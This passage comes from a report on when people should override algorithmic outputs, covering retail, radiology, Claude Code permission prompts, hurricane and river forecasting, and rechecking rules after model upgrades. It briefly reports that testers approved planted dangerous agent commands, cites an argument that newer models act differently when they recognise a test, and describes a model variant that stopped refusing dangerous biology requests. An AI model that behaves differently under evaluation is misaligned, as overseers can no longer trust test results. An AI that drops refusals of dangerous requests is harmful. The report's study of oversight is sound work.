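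*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* reports that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool for car parts reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that a growing product's sales history is a poor guide to its future sales.

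Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants at a spare parts chain increased profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation when they could change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. The experiment covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products, according to the paper's web appendix. Only 521 products were in their growth stage, so growing products can hardly explain the whole gain. Changing an input may let merchants contribute what they know about demand while the algorithm works out how much to stock. However, the two experiments may have differed in other ways, so they do not prove that changing inputs is better than changing decisions.

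None of this justifies removing the power to override altogether. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe automated pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million and, in another case, put thousands of products on sale for a penny. Anyone with the power to intervene could have spotted those errors.

### How radiologists weigh a prediction

People can also misuse an AI system's advice when they take it seriously. A study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), compared radiologists' judgments with the probabilities they should have reached by combining their own information with the AI's. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two.

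Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is six times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only the square root of six, about 2.45, and arrives at 38%.

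When the radiologist and the AI agree, ignoring the overlap in their evidence causes the opposite mistake, which is giving the AI's result too much weight. A radiologist who is already 80% sure because of a shadow on the image would become 96% sure after the same AI result. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its result adds nothing, and the radiologist should remain 80% sure. Training radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct the first mistake but could make this one worse.

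Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Angelova and colleagues add that AI predictions in the same study did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this question in an online fact-checking experiment. In 2024 they planned a second round with 2,000 participants, each assessing eight claims under every condition. People again gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overestimated their own information than because they distrusted the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the claims it was confident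 about and gave people the uncertain ones along with its predictions. However, showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the claims between people and the AI.

This supports Vaccaro and colleagues' suspicion, reported in Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, that dividing the tasks between humans and AI might have given better results for the experiments in their meta-analysis. Big Medium also concludes that collaboration suits creative work better than decisions. The fact-checking experiment adds direct evidence for dividing decisions, although results from online participants may not apply to radiologists.

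### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, can ask for approval far more often than a diagnostic program does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

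Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans for whole tasks. A plan offers more to disagree with than a single command, arrives less often, and comes when the user has a real choice to make.

An approval rate of 97% does not by itself prove carelessness. If 30 of 1,000 requested commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%. A reviewer who rejected 30 at random would have the same approval rate but catch about one harmful command. An evaluator can tell the two reviewers apart only by testing them on requests with known errors.

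Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, but a review that misses about six in seven obvious dangers still provides very little protection.

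Many users had already reduced the number of approval requests they received. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An approval log leaves out actions that didn't need approval, so it can mislead readers about how much users review.

Experienced users seem to give AI agents more freedom but interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context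 or a correction. Experienced users appear to watch the work and step in when needed, but the data do not show whether they stepped in at the right moments. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

An output rule could limit requests to those that matter most. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. Asking about only those would produce eight requests per 1,000 actions. The organisation would still need another safeguard for reversible actions that are expensive to undo, and for irreversible ones the classification misses.

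### Signs of misuse in the log

A log of overrides can show signs that people are misusing their power, but every sign also has an innocent explanation. Someone should therefore investigate before anyone changes the rule or blames the staff.

| Pattern in the log | Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve nearly every output, often within seconds | Nobody is really reviewing | Plant known errors and count how many staff catch |
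| Many very small changes | Staff are tinkering | Compute value added separately by size of change |
| A few people make most of the overrides | They ignore the rule, or their colleagues have stopped reviewing | Compare value added between people on similar cases |
| Stated reasons do not match the rule | Staff are pursuing another goal, or the rule has a gap | Compare the reason with the facts of the case |

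Twenty planted errors can be enough to expose a serious problem. If staff catch three of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 3% to 38%, which is enough to reject the claim that they catch at least half. The planted errors must not cause harm if staff approve them, and they should resemble real ones, since people may notice an absurd error and still miss a plausible one.

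It takes many more cases to evaluate individuals than a group. The bail judges averaged about 610 cases each, including about 110 overrides, and Angelova and colleagues still considered most of the individual estimates too imprecise to grade each judge reliably. An office with 20 overrides per person should not rank its staff by results. It also should not assume that the person who overrides most often is the worst, because how often the judges overrode the program did not predict how well they did.

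Reasons for overriding are easiest to check when the rule uses recorded facts. If a radiologist gives a metal implant as the reason for changing a result but the patient's file mentions none, either the file is incomplete or the reason is false. If staff often choose "other" as their reason, the rule may omit a common problem. Sometimes staff and managers want different things from the output, as when the British retailer's planners raised sales forecasts to avoid running out of stock.

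The total number of overrides can look right even when staff choose the wrong cases. Suppose the log for the invented example shows that people decided 100 cases, as the rule intends, but that 60 were type B and 40 were type A. Their decisions prevent about 14 errors in the type B cases and add about three in the type A cases. That leaves 69 errors instead of 57, so about half the benefit is lost. To notice this, the organisation has to log the type of each case and include the 40 type B cases that people left to the AI.

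### Remedies and the evidence for them

Zalando's experiments provide the best evidence for a remedy, which is to predict the quality of each proposed override and block the worst. This is a deferral policy in reverse, with a machine deciding when to accept the human's answer. It requires a forecast of the results under both answers. A retailer already has such a forecast for prices, but the forecast can't account for a fact that only the manager knows. Managers could be allowed to appeal a block by stating such a fact, although the experiments did not test this.

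Requiring a supervisor's approval makes overrides harder without forbidding them. In Allegheny County, screeners still got approval to close about a third of the calls that required it, and they were somewhat more likely to close a call that the program had put in this group by mistake. The county introduced the requirement and the score together, so nobody can separate their effects.

There is less evidence about requiring a written reason. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias, but none of the field studies described here tested a written-reason requirement by itself. Public pressure is a poor substitute. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to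 detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

A recommendation can also make a decision easier to defend. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who followed them risked less if the decision went wrong. Similarly, staff who fear blame for leaving a bad output alone may make fewer unnecessary changes if a written rule tells them when not to intervene.

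The evidence for limiting small changes comes mainly from records of past adjustments. *Against Your Better Judgment*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concluded that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited judgmental adjustments. The sales forecasts that Fildes and colleagues analysed support the same conclusion. Neither study tested a limit by imposing it on one group of staff and comparing them with another group.

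Showing people their own record worked in at least one office, in Australia's Northern Territory, where forecasters largely stopped making harmful temperature edits. The experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined also suggest that feedback helps, though that evidence is less certain. Feedback is hardest to provide when outcomes are unknown, as with detained defendants.

An organisation can test these remedies on its own staff. Where a mistake does little harm, it can block a random share of proposed overrides, as Zalando did. In courts or child protection, it would be safer to let all overrides stand and randomise the remedy, for example by asking half the staff for a written reason. If giving reasons raised the share of correct overrides from 50% to 60%, the organisation would need about 385 overrides in each group to detect the improvement, and more if a few people made most of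 them.

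## How AI weather models changed where forecasters add value

A record of past overrides shows how people compare with the machine they had at the time, and hurricane forecasting shows how quickly that comparison can go out of date. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began using AI weather models in its daily work, but it still issued forecasts every six hours and scored them as before. In its first season, one of the new models beat the official forecast on where storms would go, but generally not on how strong they would be.

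### Track and intensity in 2025

For each storm, the Hurricane Center forecasts the position of the eye (the track) and the highest sustained wind (the intensity) at eight times up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare these forecasts with their best reconstruction of what the storm did. The figures below come from the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Each cell gives the average error of the official forecast, then that of Google DeepMind's model for the same cases. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km) and intensity errors in knots.

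| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 36 | 41.9 / 34.8 | 35.2 / 34.5 | 11.7 / 11.2 | 9.3 / 10.0 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 60 | 62.2 / 50.8 | 46.7 / 42.0 | 14.1 / 13.5 | 10.1 / 12.8 |
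| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind as slightly better than the official forecast on Atlantic tracks up to 72 hours ahead, though its errors from 24 to 72 hours were 15% to 18% smaller. In the eastern Pacific, the two were level for the first day and a half, after which DeepMind was better, with errors 27% smaller at four days. On intensity, the official forecast was better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, it was clearly better at 12 hours and five days and about level with DeepMind at other lead times.

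The forecasters' Atlantic track errors were below their average for the previous five years at every lead time. At 72 hours, they also beat HCCA, the best of the centre's consensus aids, by 6 nautical miles. Consensus aids are programs that combine several models, and HCCA also corrects the models' known biases. But DeepMind's new model beat the forecasters by 15 nautical miles, more than twice their lead over HCCA.

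The 2019 Australian rules used lead time to decide who controlled a forecast, but no single cutoff would suit both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. DeepMind's advantage on Atlantic storm tracks was greatest one to three days ahead and disappeared by day five, while in the eastern Pacific it had almost no advantage before day two. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the 103 Atlantic forecasts compared at 72 hours come from at most 11 named storms, and forecasts made six hours apart share most of the same weather.

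The official forecast draws on many models, and in 2025 DeepMind's was one of them when it arrived in time, so these figures don't compare people alone with a machine. The table measures the net effect of not following DeepMind's model more closely. Early in the season the forecasters had little reason to follow it closely, because it had no operational record.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, well into Category 5, the strongest class of hurricane. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better. The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the model guidance up to four days ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, the forecasters predicted 125 knots over western Jamaica,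 which was 35 knots too low but bold for so weak a storm.

AI was part of the reason for this boldness. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) says that better regional hurricane models and the arrival of AI ensembles made forecasters more confident about issuing aggressive intensity forecasts. An ensemble is a set of alternative forecasts for the same weather, which shows how much the outcome could vary. So the forecasters used the models, including AI, to produce intensity forecasts for this storm that were more accurate than any single model's.

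Melissa intensified rapidly, meaning that its winds rose by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The preview reports that the official forecast beat all the real-time guidance, including DeepMind, on the critical success index for such storms. This index is the number of correct predictions of rapid intensification divided by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. A forecaster who predicts eight episodes, is right about five and misses another five scores 5/13, or 0.38.

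The comparison includes only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it doesn't count false alarms on other storms. This favours forecasters or models that predict rapid intensification more readily. The forecasters' advantage is probably real, given their results on Melissa, but smaller than the index shows.

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by the Miami station's hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that DeepMind's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but struggled at shorter lead times.

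### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

DeepMind's lead on track lasted into a second year. By 6 September 2026, its five-day track errors for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). On intensity, it was again about level with the forecasters, but this time HCCA beat both. Forecasters who only match DeepMind on intensity therefore no longer add anything to the best guidance available.

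In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the Hurricane Center's operations chief, Dan Brown, explains that the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids in 2026. This makes later comparisons harder to interpret, because a forecaster who copies such an aid is partly copying DeepMind's model. The official forecast could therefore improve without any change in what people contribute. To measure their contribution, the Center would have to compare the official forecast with the aid the forecaster started from.

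Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. The European and American physics-based ensembles also predicted landfall at least a day too late, according to Lowry (2026) in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

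On 7 October the forecasters moved the official track east but kept it west of both DeepMind and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Compromising between conflicting models makes sense when their errors fall on opposite sides of the true track, because the errors then partly cancel. For Isaias, the conventional models all erred to the west, so moving towards them probably made the forecast worse. The conventional models could be more accurate on another storm, so Isaias alone doesn't justify abandoning the compromise, but two seasons of track errors give a much better reason to do so.

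### A good track with a useless intensity

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics-based model is among the best in the world, also ran an AI model in 2025. Over the Atlantic and Pacific together, its track errors were smaller than the official forecast's. Its intensity forecasts, Local 10 reports, had no skill at all. Skill here means

*100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error,*

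where the baseline is a simple formula that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. For Atlantic intensity at 72 hours, the baseline error was 31.0 knots. The official forecast and DeepMind, both at 14.6, had a skill of 53%.

The European centre's physics-based model also forecast intensity poorly, with an error of 29.6 knots and a skill of only 5%. The AI model was trained to keep average errors low, using a coarse reconstruction of past weather that blurs the small, violent core of a hurricane. DeepMind avoided this weakness by adding historical records of hurricane winds to its training data.

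In August 2026 the European centre introduced a correction that cut the AI model's intensity errors to a third of their previous size in tests on the 2025 season. The correction applies to the single forecast but not yet to the ensemble. Until it does, an office could use an output rule that accepts the ensemble's tracks and ignores its winds.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

AI models also appear to be weaker at forecasting weather more extreme than anything in their training data. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected events from 2018 and 2020 that broke local records set between 1979 and 2017. For 2020 alone, they found about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records. They compared the European centre's physics-based model with three AI models, GraphCast,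 Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

Two of the three AI models had smaller errors than the physics-based model across all 2020 weather, but all three had larger errors on record heat. They predicted temperatures that were too low, and their errors grew the further an event exceeded the old record. Results for cold and wind were similar. A forecaster might conclude that they should raise AI temperature forecasts whenever record heat is possible.

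That conclusion is too simple, because the study scored only records that occurred. Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, also counted false alarms, using forecasts for 2022. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the physics-based model predicted about 152, with 53 correct and 99 false alarms. An AI model called Aurora predicted only 38, with 27 correct and 11 false alarms. Replacing Aurora's forecast with the physics-based one would catch 26 more records but add 88 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile for someone if a miss harms them more than 3.4 times as much as a false alarm.

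The AI models' forecasts are cautious because engineers trained the models to minimise squared error. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 42°C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 36°C, and the record is 40°C. The training pushes a model towards the average, 37.8°C, which is below the record despite the 30% chance of breaking it. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, so it will sometimes show 42°C. If a forecaster raised every such AI forecast to 42°C, the average squared error would more than triple, from 7.6 to 25.2.

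The AI forecast may therefore contain useful information that the average hides. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tests this by converting each model's single forecasts into probabilities, based on how that model's past forecasts turned out. After this correction, GraphCast beat the physics-based model for every variable, type of record and lead time considered. A program can apply this correction, so forecasters don't need to do it by hand.

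Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for heat records were 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI ensemble.

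The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather of 2022. One had about 623,000 heat records and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI ensembles' advantage on records largely disappeared against one of the reconstructions, but they again did better at 5,778 weather stations, by a smaller margin. The study covers only temperature in a single year, so it doesn't show whether AI ensembles are also better on record wind or extreme rain.

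No human edited any of these forecasts. Australian forecasters improved on the guidance in the extreme heat of 2019–20, but that guidance was an older blend of models. We don't know whether they could improve on an AI ensemble today.

### River forecasts in California and Nevada

Forecasters seem to have kept a larger advantage on floods. In *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting*, Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared machine-learning models with forecasts issued by the California Nevada River Forecast Center, whose forecasters run a physics-based river model and adjust its results. The forecasters did better on both general forecasts and flood alerts, at lead times of up to 96 hours. According to Eos, the comparison covered 50 locations between 2012 and 2022, and the machine-learning models could be more accurate at very short lead times.

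The test favored the machine-learning models in one respect, because Tran and colleagues gave them the rain that actually fell, while the forecasters had to rely on weather forecasts with known biases. In daily use, a model would have to use the same biased rain forecasts, so its disadvantage would presumably be greater. Comparing the models with issued forecasts is also a harder test than the usual comparison with a simplified computer model.

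The test was also unfair, or at least does not show whether forecasters' edits improve a model's forecast, which is what an override rule depends on. The forecasters had their own river model, so the study compared that model and their edits together against the machine-learning models. Their edits could have made a good river model's forecasts worse and still left them ahead of the machine-learning forecasts. Only a comparison with the river model's saved, unedited output could rule this out.

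The forecasters may also have had information that the machine-learning models lacked, such as planned dam releases. Eos attributes their success to recognising model errors and allowing for poor input data. If so, an office that adopted a machine-learning model would still want forecasters to check it, but the study didn't test whether their changes would improve its forecasts. It also didn't test a rule that has forecasters leave most forecasts unchanged.

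The study is good evidence against replacing this office with the models tested, but much weaker evidence that forecasters should keep adjusting every river forecast.

### What forecasters say is left for them

Wallace Hogsett, then the Hurricane Center's science officer, gave the traditional answer in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. He said that over many storms the official forecast was more skilful and consistent than any individual model. That was a fair description of the older models, the best of which had about 5% less skill than the official forecast on Atlantic tracks at most lead times from 2023 to 2025. His claim did not hold for DeepMind's track forecasts in 2025, and was even further from true in 2026.

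Brown makes a narrower argument, which the scores support better. He says an algorithm does not look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. If that is the forecasters' advantage, it should be greatest for intensity in the next few hours, when fresh observations matter most. At 12 hours, the official forecast beat every model on Atlantic intensity. It beat DeepMind by about a knot in both oceans, though HCCA was slightly better than the official forecast in the eastern Pacific. Part of the forecasters' advantage may come from timing. When a model finishes too late for a forecast, the centre uses the model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength.

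Brown also says that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, leaving specialists to decide which to believe. Officials planning an evacuation benefit from steady forecasts, and Local 10 reports that the forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to provide them. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, for example, DeepMind had the smallest track errors overall, but its track shifted back and forth at first while the official track moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

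The claim about steadiness needs evidence from more than one storm. In the verification report, official tracks from 2023 to 2025 were steadier than those of five models and consensus aids, but the five did not include DeepMind. A program could also steady DeepMind's forecast by averaging its last few runs. The forecasters' caution is worth keeping only if it combines accuracy and steadiness better than that average does.

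The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, says its meteorologists will remain part of the forecasting process, using their knowledge "where it counts". A team called the Expert Weather Hub advises on updates to model output. This is close to an intervention rule, but a rule would have to specify which cases count. Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, has named one, unprecedented events. Tech Monitor reports her view that people are still needed to interpret them and to validate results.

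Melissa fits Dale's view, since forecasters predicted the intensity of an exceptional storm better than every model did. The studies of record heat don't fit it, because a physics-based model beat the early AI models, and newer AI models have since beaten that model. People don't necessarily predict an event better than models do just because it is unprecedented.

These scores don't measure other parts of the job. The Met Office meteorologist Aidan McGivern says in BBC News' *Could AI cost me my job as a weather forecaster?* that people want presenters they trust, who can explain the data in a way that makes sense. That is a reason to have a person present the forecast, but it doesn't justify letting that person change the numbers.

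### Which outputs need a different rule

Hurricane track forecasting would change the most. Until 2025 the record supported letting forecasters weigh the models as they thought best. A rule based on the last two seasons would have them start from DeepMind, or from a consensus aid that weights it heavily, beyond the first 12 to 36 hours. They would need a specific reason to depart from it, and disagreement from other models would no longer be enough. One reason could be that an aircraft found the storm's centre well away from where the model run had placed it. Another could be a sudden jump between runs, in which case forecasters could keep the old track until the next run confirmed the change. Forecasters can recognise both conditions on duty, and the hurricane centre could score each one separately.

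For intensity, forecasters should keep control in the first day and when rapid intensification is likely. The evidence for keeping control during rapid intensification is weaker because of how the centre selected the storms. For other intensity forecasts, the 2026 results suggest starting from HCCA and changing it only for a stated reason. Those results cover only part of a season, so the centre should check them against the full year before tightening the rule.

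The rule for extreme heat now depends on the kind of forecast. If the model issues a single temperature and its training pulled its forecasts towards the average, a forecaster should check that temperature whenever a record is possible. Adding the probability of a record is usually better than raising the temperature. If the model issues well-calibrated probabilities, forecasters should leave them alone unless they have observations that the model lacked. They can still issue a warning when the chance of a heatwave is 30%, because that decision depends on the harm a missed heatwave would do.

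For river levels, the results give no reason to take control away from forecasters at lead times of a day or more. For the first few hours, where machine learning sometimes did better, the office could run a model alongside the official forecast without affecting it, and save the unedited output of both.

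## Keeping an override rule valid after the model changes

An upgrade can make a useful override rule harmful without anyone noticing. Suppose the organisation in the invented example sees its 1,000 cases every month, and its supplier replaces the model with one that errs on 4% of type A cases and 10% of type B cases. People still err on 12% of both types, and the old rule still sends all 100 type B cases to a human.

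| Arrangement | Errors, old model | Expense, old model | Errors, new model | Expense, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 80 | €16,000 | 46 | €9,200 |
| Old rule | 57 | €15,400 | 48 | €13,600 |

At €200 per error and €40 per review, the rule saved €600 a month before the upgrade and now loses €4,400 a month. People make 12 errors on type B, where the new model would make 10. But a manager who watches only the total number of errors sees it fall from 57 to 48 after the upgrade and has no reason to suspect the rule.

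### Deciding before the evidence is conclusive

By the earlier sample-size formula, it takes about 3,800 cases to distinguish error rates of 12% and 10%, if the human and the model both answer every case and their errors are unrelated. At 100 type B cases a month, collecting that many would take 38 months. If the human and the model tend to fail on the same cases, 1,200 might be enough, but collecting them would still take a year.

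Models are replaced faster than that. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*) and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) for its successor on 17 November, 75 days later. The organisation would see about 250 type B cases in that time.

The organisation only has to find out whether a review is worth €40, which means preventing at least 0.2 errors, rather than which party is more accurate. Suppose the model silently answers one month's 100 type B cases and the results match the true error rates. The estimated number of errors prevented by human review is then −0.02 per case, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.07. Even at the top of that interval, a review saves only about €13, so the organisation can drop the rule after a month.

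If a review cost €10, settling the question would take about 310 cases, more than a month's data would provide. The organisation can still compare the worst plausible results of each choice. Dropping the rule could cost about €330 a month, and keeping it about €3,100. The organisation should therefore drop the rule and continue collecting data.

This reasoning is weaker for rare cases with severe consequences. If errors are ten times as harmful in 20 of the 100 type B cases, a month's results on those 20 are compatible with each review saving €350 or losing €430. Continuing to review them costs €800 a month, which is reasonable while we know almost nothing about how the new model handles them, provided someone has set a date to reconsider the reviews.

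### The feedback trap

All of this assumes that the organisation has the model's answers on type B cases. Under the old rule, a human decides all of those cases. Unless the organisation also runs the model on them, its records won't show whether the model's error rate has fallen from 35% to 10%. This is the feedback trap, in which a rule stays in force because the party it excludes from a type of case produces no evidence of having improved at it.

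The same problem can arise when a person's performance changes. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers to a tired expert cannot detect when the expert has recovered. Their policy uses the expert's latest checked answer as a sign of current performance, and keeps that value until it sends the expert another case. If a radiologist gets the last case before lunch wrong and is sent no others, the policy will still be relying on that answer at four o'clock.

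The trap is worse when the organisation learns only whether the delivered answer was right, a situation Dang and colleagues study. If a human classifies a news story as "markets" and an editor rejects that, nobody knows whether the model's answer, "economics", would have been correct. Saved answers can be scored only if someone records the true answer. This problem doesn't arise when there are only two possible answers, because rejecting one shows that the other is correct.

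### Collecting evidence on both parties

Shadow outputs are the most direct remedy, and their cost depends on whether the model's answers or people's answers are missing. Running the model on the 100 type B cases that people decide costs little beyond computing time. Having people answer all 900 type A cases would cost €36,000 a month. A random sample of 45 a month would cost €1,800, but confirming that people make more errors than the new model on type A (12% versus 4%) would take about four months of such samples.

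Shadow outputs don't help when the decision determines whether there is an outcome to score, as with bail. The organisation then has to let the excluded party decide a few cases for real, chosen by lottery because staff would probably pick the easy ones. Suppose the machine gets 10 of the 100 type B cases each month. If it is still as bad as the old model, this adds 2.3 errors, which cost €460, but saves €400 in reviews, for a net cost of €60 a month. But collecting 100 cases takes ten months. Cases where an error could do severe harm should stay out of the lottery.

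Replaying old cases is much faster. If the organisation has kept a year of type B cases with the human answers and outcomes, it can run a new version on all 1,200 before anyone relies on it. With the error rates above, the interval for value added would run from about −0.045 to 0.005, enough to retire the rule on the first day. The organisation has to store the complete inputs, which may raise privacy problems. Last year's cases may also differ from this year's, and the new model may have been trained on them, which would make it look better than it is. A model may also behave differently when it treats the replay as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's newest models do this more often than earlier ones.

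A fixed set of test cases can also catch faults that an upgrade introduces. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model refuses certain dangerous biology requests. With external filters switched off, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused them, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access. After it reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the change in the model.

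An expiry date makes somebody check a rule even if nothing seems wrong. The Weather Company's forecasters gave each of their filters an end time, but those filters covered hours or days of weather. A rule about a model should name the version it was measured on and lapse when that version changes or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. The organisation must decide beforehand what happens if nobody renews the rule. If review stops, the organisation can lose a safeguard it still needs because staff were too busy to renew it. If review continues, the organisation in the example pays €4,000 a month until someone finds time to check the rule. It could let review stop for ordinary cases and continue for severe ones.

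### Alarms and the timing of checks

Changes also happen between upgrades, when new kinds of cases arrive or staff change. An organisation can detect such drift with a running total, which statisticians call a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose the new model normally makes 36 errors a month on type A, and the organisation tolerates six more. Each month it adds the number of errors above 42 to the total, or subtracts the shortfall if there are fewer, and never lets the total go below zero. If the next three months bring 45, 50 and 49 errors, the total goes from 3 to 11 to 18. An alarm set at 15 would sound in the third month, although no single month looked alarming. A lower threshold detects drift sooner but produces more false alarms, each of which must be investigated.

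Most alarms are designed to detect deterioration, so the upgrade in the example would not have set one off. The organisation also needs an alarm that goes off when the party not making the decision improves. The model's silent errors on type B fall from 35 to 10 in the first month, a far larger drop than chance would produce.

When outcomes take years to appear, as in cancer screening, how often the human and the model disagree gives an earlier signal. If their errors are independent, the human disagrees with the old model on about 39% of type B cases and with the new model on about 20%. This fall shows that something has changed, but not which of them improved, so it is a reason to check the rule but not yet to drop it.

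Checks also have to be spread over time. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a system that repeatedly chooses among *K* options whose quality changes, and can check the result of its choice only *B* times in *T* rounds. They measure its total shortfall compared with always choosing the option that is best at the time. Apart from slowly growing factors, the best achievable guarantee is proportional to

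*T × (K × V / B)^(1/3),*

where *V* is the total amount of change. Halving the shortfall therefore takes eight times as many checks. If nothing changed, four times as many would do, because the exponent would be one half.

The method reserves roughly half the checks so that no long period goes without any, and it releases more when checking falls behind a steady pace. An organisation that can run 48 audits a year would do better with about four a month than with all 48 in January. If it ran them all in January, a change in February would go unnoticed for most of a year. The theory does not cover upgrades announced in advance, and it makes sense to save some audits for those.

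### Policies that follow a changing human

A learned policy can make some of these adjustments automatically. Mou and colleagues' policy sends a case to the human when the human is currently more likely than the model to be right. They built two versions. One has a separate deferral output for each position in a session, so it learns how well people usually do on the fortieth picture, for example. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases and also receives the human's latest checked result.

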